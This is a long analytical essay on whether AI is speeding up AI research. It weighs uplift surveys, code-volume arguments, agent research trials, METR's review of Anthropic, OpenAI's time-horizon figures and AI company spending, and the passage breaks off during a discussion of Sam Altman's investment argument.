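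The change between years may be more reliable than the values, because if people exaggerate by the same factor every year, the exaggeration cancels out when we divide one year's answer by another's. The answers rose 1.5-fold, from 1.3 to 2, in a year when the ECI rose by about 15 points. That is roughly 3% per point, while self-sustaining acceleration requires about 15% in the growth model of Cunningham and colleagues. However, respondents had to remember how useful AI was a year earlier, and exaggeration may have grown along with enthusiasm for the tools.

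### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

A large time saving on some tasks can add little to total output. METR (2026) gives an example in which Claude cuts the time for certain tasks by 80%, making people five times as fast at them. If those tasks account for 11% of output, total output rises by only about 17%. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because people tend to use AI for the tasks that suit it best.

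Coding takes up a larger share of AI research, but researchers also choose questions, plan experiments and interpret results. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, with no help on anything else. If every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, a project that took 16 days now takes nine, one for coding and eight for other work, so research becomes about 1.8 times as fast.

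The gain is larger if extra code can make up for less of the other work, for example by letting a researcher test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. The general formula is

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

where U is researcher uplift (the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output), β is the share of time that coding took before AI, and g is the speed-up in coding. The elasticity of substitution, σ, here applies to coding and other work, and is zero for fixed proportions. At σ = 1 the formula becomes $U = g^{\beta}$, and an eightfold speed-up in half the work gives an uplift of about 2.8.

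### Kwa's argument from the amount of code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this implies a researcher uplift above 2, but this is a personal opinion and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

An eightfold rise in code is different from an eightfold rise in coding speed, because researchers may also change how much time they spend coding. Kwa assumes that they divide their time in the way that helps research most and that they used to spend half of it coding. The table compares what each rise implies.

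| σ | Uplift if coding is 8 times as fast | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Uplift if there is 8 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | impossible | – |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 23 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 |

The last column hardly changes. If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it as it gets faster. To produce eight times as much code, they must have become 23 times as fast at coding, which frees a lot of time for other work. If coding is a good substitute, they spend more time on it and need a much smaller speed-up. Coding and other work can't be needed in fixed proportions here, because the amount of code could then at most double.

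The estimate depends more on how much of the job used to be coding. Kwa's figure of one half comes from asking people what seems reasonable. If the true share was 30%, the uplift at σ = 1 would be 1.9. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, Kwa gets an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7.

A more serious objection is that AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which implies an uplift of roughly 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa replies that Anthropic's output per person had reached 2.5 times its old level by the end of 2025, when AI was writing most of the code, and has more than tripled since. Wordier code probably explains little of that later growth.

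Much of the new code may also be barely useful, such as tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's first trial, suggests that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and that about half the code might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code and an uplift of about 1.6, compared with Kwa's own central estimate of around 2.5. Deciding between these estimates would require examining what the code does and whether research projects used it, and only Anthropic has the data to do that.

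AI progress would speed up by less than the uplift in researchers' labour, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that raises the speed-up in labour to the power 0.55. By this rule, an uplift of 2.8 would speed up research by a factor of 1.8, and an uplift of 1.6 by a factor of 1.3.

### When agents do a whole research project

Some forecasts assume that people will hand entire projects to AI. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables receives data unlike the data it was built to handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend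 on AI use, and separate credits for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nearly all of the test's twelve collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

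The agents did much worse when an idea failed. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those of the original authors, but rejected them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other gave up on all six of its approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days writing up a negative result. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

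A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software ended much the same way, although that agent used its whole budget in just over two days. This makes it less likely that the agent software caused the failures. Still, the test covers only two papers, and both models now have successors. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

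The result is good evidence that agents could not run open-ended research alone in the summer of 2026. It is much weaker evidence about how much agents help researchers, because a person who supplied the judgement the agents lacked might have gained a lot from their engineering. It's also unclear how much of the work at AI companies resembles a conference paper, and much of that work consists of improving a known score.

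### Measuring experimental judgement

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set out to test that kind of work in *TasteVal*. They created eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or modelling human preferences, each with a numerical score. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code. This keeps a model's programming ability from affecting its score. Each attempt can use one high-end chip for 40 hours.

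Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and used the best attempt at each task as the standard. A model's compute multiplier is the amount of computing the expert needs to reach a score divided by the amount the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

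Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 and an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since.

The final scores show no such acceleration. The quality of models' solutions after 40 hours has improved steadily, doubling every 14.6 months. The two measures can differ this much because progress within an attempt tends to slow down. Once the score is rising slowly, a slightly better plan can reach the expert's result many hours sooner and still finish only a little ahead. The multiplier matters to a company that wants the same results in less time on the same hardware, but it is a poor guide to whether AI finds things that people would not.

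Jaffe and Sherburn looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' submissions and found none that used a new component. Nearly all were standard recipes or combinations of published methods. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so this is weak evidence that AI is less original than people. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to make inventing something worthwhile.

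The tasks are also easier than real research in that the model can always check its score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. This may help explain why Kirgis and colleagues got a different result. Claude Opus 4.8, the model whose papers the authors rejected, has a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, close to that of the best human experts. It did well when it could use a score to tell whether an idea worked, but badly when it had to judge that for itself.

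### How strong a feedback these results imply

Dividing each gain by the rise in the ECI over the same period puts the results on the scale that the growth models use.

| Evidence | What improves | Gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | Value of a worker's output | about 3% |
| Anthropic's merged code, late 2025 to mid-2026 | A researcher's output | about 8% |
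| TasteVal, since December 2025 | Results from a given amount of experimental computing | about 15% |

The figure for merged code comes from Kwa's model at σ = 1 and assumes the ECI rose at its usual 15 points a year. Constant wordiness in AI code would not affect the figure, but a growing share of useless code would make it too high.

TasteVal's figure happens to match the threshold of about 15%, but it covers only one part of research. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing, the two higher figures combine to about 11% per point, and even that assumes AI already designs all of a company's experiments. Using the survey's figure for labour instead gives about 8%.

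Jaffe and Sherburn do a fuller calculation for a company in which AI has replaced every researcher. The loop sustains itself if one more ECI point is worth at least 21% more copies of the same AI. The estimates given earlier range from 15% to 30%. If people still account for a third of research spending, the threshold rises to the upper half of that range. Once experiments take up more than about 30% of spending, no value in the range is high enough. Jaffe and Sherburn also put their rate into a model by the AI Futures Project, and the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call both exercises naive extrapolations.

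Neither the survey nor TasteVal can support a long-range forecast. TasteVal's fast trend covers less than a year, and the interval for its doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months. If that trend continued for two years, the multiplier would grow between 28-fold and 18,000-fold. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on, and the agents in the test by Kirgis and colleagues were weakest at similar decisions.

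### A trial that would settle more

METR has proposed several ways to repair its programmer trial, including higher pay for short, intensive sessions and a fixed set of tasks that developers cannot choose. The post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests giving the same tasks to new engineers each time a new model comes out. Fifty one-hour tasks would cost around $10,000 per model, and perhaps ten times that with experts in AI research.

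A trial that compares AI models with each other lets every participant use AI, which removes the main reason people refuse to take part in trials that compare AI with no AI. It also measures how much more research people get done when the AI improves, and the feedback from AI progress to AI research depends on this.

An AI company could run the same comparison on real research by randomly giving some teams its current model and others a model about 8 ECI points weaker. The teams would have equal staff and computing, and judges would compare their results without knowing which team had which model. If the feedback were strong enough to sustain itself, the teams with the better model should achieve about 3.4 times as much as the others, but at the survey's rate they would achieve only about 1.3 times as much. The 246 short tasks in METR's first trial could have been enough to distinguish these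 outcomes, but research projects take months and their results vary far more, so the company would need many teams.

It would also have to keep its best model from some of its researchers for months while competitors used theirs. A single trial would measure the gain per point only for that pair of models, so finding out whether the gain is rising would mean repeating the trial with later models.

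## Evidence from inside the AI companies

AI companies already hold records that could help answer the same question as such a trial, including test scores for unreleased models, compute use, and logs of the work staff give to AI. They keep most of these records secret. But in autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR examine many of its records, and OpenAI and Google published figures on how often their agents finish real tasks. METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Naam concluded from the OpenAI and Google figures that AI is much weaker, and improving much more slowly, than benchmarks suggest.

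### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to their report, which thezvi quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, training compute by area, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal staff surveys. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded the most sensitive topics. Anthropic declined a few of their data requests, as The Indian Express notes.

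METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup came from AI. It had reason to expect no large change in pace, because research problems get harder as the easy ones run out. Progress should speed up only if some input to research grows much faster than it used to.

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true factor were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Most of the team held this view, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement among them.

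### A steeper line or a single step

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. On this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

METR's estimate depends partly on three unreleased Anthropic models, which its report calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a factor of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

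Without the internal models, the scores could reflect a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the earlier trend in April, but Anthropic placed the later Claude Opus 4.7 back on that trend, as a commenter on the post *Over eight months of progress in two* points out. In thezvi's view, the internal models rule out a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

Toby Ord still sees a jump in the data. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time gain, and allowing for that gain lowers the factor to 1.4. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez calls this the strongest objection she has seen. She also reports a reply from AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, that the scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic did not redact.

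Ord and METR agree about how far Anthropic got in the past year but disagree about the next year. If Ord is right, about half a year's worth of progress at the old pace came from a step that Anthropic could repeat only with another unusually large training run.

METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and other sets of benchmarks and models. The factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, with most results close to 2. It fell to 1.4 when METR included all developers. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, which is easier than moving ahead of them, or its earlier models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

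METR also concedes that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If that rate was 20% below normal, the factor falls from 1.9 to 1.5. The factor for all developers is therefore a better starting point for forecasting the whole industry. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced after checking it against public data.

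### Why METR credits AI

Anthropic's training compute was growing both before and after October 2025. If capability is linear in the logarithm of effective compute, compute can speed up the index only by growing faster than before. On the earlier figures for leading developers, compute grows 3.75-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so compute would have to grow about 42-fold a year to double the index's pace by itself. METR, which had Anthropic's compute records, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

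A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration. METR thinks such causes probably played a large part in late 2025 but do not explain why the faster pace has lasted. Its best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it stresses that this number is very uncertain.

Some of the reasoning is public. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Anthropic's researchers also described how AI had changed their work, and one said they had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR heard that AI mostly assists people and does little research fully on its own, though there are signs this will soon change.

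The timing is weak evidence because it rests on one date at one company. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This may conflict with METR's conclusion less than it seems to, because METR ruled out only training compute. The money Anthropic spends on running Claude for its researchers counts as both extra spending and help from AI.

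We can compare the 80% estimate with the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb for turning faster labour into faster research, that 1.7-fold speedup requires a researcher uplift of about 2.6. Kwa's central estimate from the code was about 2.5. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are not independent, because METR's team also saw Anthropic's code counts.

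Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considers this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains are not the same as gains for the whole company. Under Greenblatt's rule, a real 12-fold productivity gain would make research almost four times as fast, which is above METR's range.

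Earlier estimates were far lower. *wunan's shortform* discusses Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 4.5, in which heavy users reported a median gain of twofold and a mean above threefold. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times some months later. The polls covered different groups of people using different models, so the rise from 2 to 12 does not measure how fast the real gain grew.

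### What readers cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can compare the index estimate with public scores, but they cannot see how METR reached the 80% figure. METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

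The redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for forecasting. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months. Its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more details, so it is not confident in this result. It also found a significant risk of even faster acceleration. Even if METR is right, a bottleneck could still appear in the second or third year.

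Two more facts affect how far to trust the assessment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) explains that METR accepts no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rapid progress may attract investors, but it also brought the company closer to one of its own safety thresholds.

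### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers.

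In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and thought the public risk report understated the acceleration overall.

METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence before, in a review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It found that the report relied on a small, coarse staff survey that provided little evidence about the level of risk. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one when summarising the survey. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

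Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, responded to the November assessment by saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

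Anthropic then acknowledged in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expected from its next models. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to.

METR's estimate of 1.9 has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from one of 2.03, so a threshold of exactly 2 works badly. Anthropic's public estimates rose from "at least 1.5" to 1.7 in the weeks before METR published its figure. Part of that increase came from adding new models to the calculation, so extrapolating from it would overstate how quickly the pace is rising.

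### How much research Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, so rating errors could affect the trend.

Benjamin Todd extrapolated the series and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August 2026 reaches 50% in February 2027 and 90% around the end of 2027. A logistic curve through the same two points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are much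 harder than the first.

The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how fast research moves. If Claude takes over many routine tasks while people remain responsible for the few that slow a project down, the share can rise quickly with little gain in speed. A model that leads none of the work can still speed up research by saving its users a great deal of time.

Usefulness in research can also rise without much change in benchmark scores, as it did with Anthropic's internal Model 2. The model scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, which thezvi calculates in *Anthropic Risk Report* to be about a month of progress. Yet it did much better than Claude Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of whether a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. METR also notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

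Anthropic's best-known figure is an eightfold rise in merged code. The company says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

### OpenAI's published figures

Judging by its published figures, OpenAI has not let an outside group study its research as METR studied Anthropic's, but it has released more numbers that outsiders can analyse. In September 2026 it reported how often its agents completed real research tasks of different lengths in each month from January to July. In November it published a longer, more detailed series using a revised method. Naam says OpenAI has set the standard for transparency, and calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace.

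The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding AI rose 100-fold. This shows how quickly OpenAI's researchers adopted these tools, but it doesn't measure how much more research they completed. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and if it is now above 1%, it cannot grow 100-fold again.

thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has a record of its pretraining progress covering several years. The company has proposed that others publish the same measure and use it to help pace development. OpenAI's pretraining progress recently recovered, and if pretraining picked up at other companies too, this may also explain some of the recent acceleration in AI. AI could have contributed to OpenAI's recovery, but this record alone cannot show whether it did.

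### Naam's reading of real work

Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His benchmark-based estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google. By Naam's account, the AI Futures Project's original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks that AI could complete by a factor of more than 100.

He also argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI's horizon on real tasks at 80% success lengthened far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Google has published figures for only one period, so the evidence that the gap is growing comes only from OpenAI.

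Short working times in practice do not always mean that a model is weak. Anthropic's researchers found that even turns at the 99.9th percentile in its coding tool lasted about 42 minutes, while METR had estimated a horizon of nearly five hours. In a passage that Ftrain quotes, the researchers explain that the two numbers are not directly comparable because users interrupt the model, the model stops to ask questions, and METR's figure is the time a person would need. Naam's comparison avoids much of this problem because it uses agents' success rates on tasks whose length is measured by how long a person would take.

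Growth looks different in OpenAI's figures at lower success rates. In October its agents completed 86% of tasks under 15 minutes and 46% of tasks between two and four hours. If typical tasks in those groups take a person 8 and 170 minutes, fitting METR's type of curve to both results gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

In March the agents had completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. If the curve was equally steep then, the 50% horizon was about 26 minutes. That would mean the horizon grew fivefold in seven months, doubling about every three months, as fast as the benchmark trend. With a steeper curve, such as one with β = 1 in METR's formula, the doubling time would be closer to four and a half months.

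This does not refute Naam, who looked at a shorter period and a higher success rate. Agents may have become much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones, in which case the 50% horizon would grow quickly and the 80% horizon slowly. The 50% horizon may matter more to a company that can check every result, but leaving agents unsupervised requires a long horizon at a higher success rate, probably well above 80%.

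### How fast scores and slow gains fit together

Real research tasks, unlike METR's benchmark tasks, include unclear requests, missing information and broken tools. Suppose an agent runs into a problem of this kind once in every four hours of human working time, on average, and each one ends the attempt. Its chance of getting through a task that takes t hours is then

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{e^{-t/4}}{1 + t/h}$$

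where h is its 50% horizon on clean benchmark tasks and β is 1. If its 80% benchmark horizon is 4 hours, its 80% horizon on real work is 43 minutes. If the benchmark horizon then grows tenfold to 40 hours, the horizon on real work grows only to 52 minutes. Even an agent that never failed a benchmark task would be stuck at 54 minutes until it learned to handle these problems or people removed them.

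The four-hour figure is invented, and real agents can recover from some problems, but the example shows how benchmark scores can keep improving while reliable work in a company hardly changes. Real horizons could also jump without any improvement in the model if a company gives agents better access to its documents and a way to ask questions.

Changes in the mix of tasks can also hide progress. As agents improve, researchers are likely to give them harder work, and a two-hour task in October may be vaguer than one in March. The success rate then rises more slowly than the agents' ability. OpenAI could test this by giving its old and new models the same sample of real tasks.

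Slow gains in autonomy don't prevent AI from speeding up research. An agent that reliably completes only 16-minute pieces of work can save time all day if a person sets up each piece and checks the result. This is consistent with METR's finding that the acceleration comes mainly from assistance, and with the test by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents failed to complete whole papers. But setup and checking limit the benefit. If they take a third of the time the work used to take, even an instant agent can make the person only three times as productive.

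### What each measure can support

Anthropic's index is the better guide to next year's scores on well-specified tasks, because it measures them directly and METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year. The plausible range is still wide, since the next 12 months could bring as much progress as 1.3 to 3 years at the pace before October 2025. METR is less sure how the acceleration carries over to broader, less clearly defined tasks.

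Progress on those broader tasks matters more for forecasting full automation, because a company cannot remove people from research while agents fail one short task in seven. The table shows how long it would take to reach an 80% horizon of one working month (167 hours) from each of Naam's two figures for OpenAI.

| Doubling time | Starting from the benchmark estimate, 8.8 hours | Starting from real tasks, 16 minutes |
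|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 years | 6.2 years |
| 12 months | 4.2 years | 9.3 years |

Starting from real tasks adds almost two years even at the fastest rate, and five at the slowest, where the milestone moves from 2030 to around 2036. Neither column includes self-sustaining acceleration, which would shorten the later doublings.

OpenAI's next updates could narrow this range quickly if the company keeps its method the same. Its 80% horizon on real tasks should pass two hours by October 2027 if it doubles every four months, but would reach only about half an hour by then if it doubles every year.

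## Company spending and the payoffs it expects

AI companies have kept their models' time horizons doubling partly by buying more computing power every year. On the figures used earlier, growth in hardware spending accounts for more than a third of the annual rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Extending that trend for five years therefore also means predicting that executives, lenders and shareholders will keep paying for the growth in hardware.

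### When building pays

A company gains by building a data centre if the payoff it expects, discounted to today, exceeds the cost. Money that arrives later is worth less, because the company could have invested it elsewhere in the meantime. The condition is

$$\frac{pV}{(1+r)^{T}} > K$$

where K is the cost, V the payoff if the project succeeds, p the probability of success, T the number of years until the payoff, and r the discount rate.

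Suppose a hypothetical company can spend $100 billion now for a chance at $2 trillion in five years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the $2 trillion is worth $1.24 trillion today, so the project breaks even if the chance of success is about 8%. The company expects to gain $24 billion if it estimates the chance at 10%, and to lose $25 billion if it estimates the chance at 6%.

Nobody can measure the difference between a 10% chance and a 6% chance of something that has never happened. Two well-informed boards can therefore reach opposite decisions, and one board can change its decision after a single disappointing model. The break-even point can also move even when nothing about AI has changed.

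| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Discount rate of 15% instead of 10% | 10% |
| Payoff after ten years instead of five | 13% |
| Payoff of $1 trillion instead of $2 trillion | 16% |
| Half the cost already spent | 4% |

The last row shows why spending reacts slowly to bad news. A company that has already put $50 billion into a half-built data centre, and could not sell it for much, compares only the remaining $50 billion with the payoff, so it will finish that data centre and cancel the next one. This is one reason the supply of computing power is easier to predict for next year than for 2030.

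### The cost of falling behind

Suppose two companies face the same choice, and only one can win the $2 trillion. Each also has an existing business that will be worth $500 billion in five years, and the winner takes the loser's. If both build, each has an even chance of gaining $2.5 trillion or losing $500 billion, for an average gain of $1 trillion. A company that stays out while the other builds loses $500 billion. If the prize exists, building is worth $1.5 trillion more than staying out, and each company should build if it thinks the chance that the prize exists is above 11%.

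Together, however, the two companies spend $200 billion on a prize of $2 trillion and break even at 16%. Between 11% and 16%, each company is right to build even though the two would be better off if neither did.

Anthropic appears to see itself in this position. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic claims in its prospectus (the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public) that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves self-improving AI. Some investors see the same motive across the industry and are warier of it. Todd Schoenberger, a fund manager quoted in CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026), thinks the companies are trying to outspend one another without having shown that the spending pays off.

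Rivalry can keep companies spending heavily when the payoff is in doubt, but only while they have money, so their sources of funding also matter.

### What the large companies spend

Published figures for AI spending and revenue include both money already spent or earned and plans or projections. The newest figures are usually plans or projections, which are less certain.

| Year | Capital expenditure of the four largest US cloud companies | Kind of figure |
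|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $410 billion | Past spending |
| 2026 | about $725 billion | Plans after first-quarter results |
| 2027 | about $935 billion | A broker's projection |

The first two figures come from a 2026 Tom's Hardware count covering Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The third comes from a note by the Indian broker JM Financial, described in NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026). JM Financial starts from a slightly higher figure for 2026, $730 billion. The companies will not give guidance for 2027 until late January.

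If the projection is right, spending growth will slow from 77% in 2026 to 28% in 2027, and the annual increase will shrink from about $315 billion to $205 billion.

The companies are also nearing the limit of what they can fund from earnings. In the September quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had capital expenditure that exceeded the cash from their operations. They can cover the gap for some time from savings, loans or new shares. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Meta aims to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. But once a company relies on outside money, its spending depends on what lenders and investors believe.

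### Anthropic's revenue and losses

Anthropic's prospectus makes its finances unusually easy to study, but its annual revenue figure varies more than tenfold depending on the period used. Revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the 12 months to September 2026, or roughly $35 billion in total for about 5,300 employees. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so the run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $68 billion.

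All three figures are accurate. The run rate is the best guide to the company's present size, but at $68 billion it is about twice what customers paid over the past year. As a forecast of revenue, it will be too high if customers leave and too low if growth continues.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. A year of growth at the first rate would multiply revenue by 35, and a year at the second would multiply it by 4.6. thezvi attributes the slowdown to a weak run of Anthropic models and strong competition from OpenAI, and expects growth to pick up again.

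Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of the loss involved no payment. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it would owe, and under accounting rules, that increase counts as a loss.

The operating result is a better measure of the business. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Nolan also mentions $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and pay in shares, Anthropic was profitable in both quarters, but its margin fell from 19% to 15%.

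OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish such accounts. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. OpenAI has not confirmed this figure, which is a run rate and does not show the company's losses.

### Promises to buy computing power

To get cheaper capacity, Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under agreements with no fixed amount.

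Only $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The IPO was a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic can therefore pay for next year's computing without more money from investors.

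The full $895 billion equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can comfortably make the later payments if its revenue grows several-fold more, but if revenue levels off, sales will not cover them. The contracts are strong evidence about how much computing Anthropic will use in 2027, but much weaker evidence about 2031, because a company that cannot pay will renegotiate.

### Altman's argument for exponential investment

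In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered a general reason to expect spending to keep growing. Altman's *Three Observations* (2025) starts from three claims:

1. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, in the wording that PC Gamer quotes.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
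3. When intelligence rises by equal steps, its value to society rises faster than exponentially.

From the third claim he concludes that "we see no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

The first claim alone would be a reason to stop investing, because costs soon become enormous if every equal step in intelligence needs ten times the resources. The investment pays off only if the value of the AI keeps up with its cost. The table below compares two hypothetical cases. In both, the first $10 billion produces AI worth $50 billion, but each further step multiplies that value by 5 in one case and by 20 in the other.

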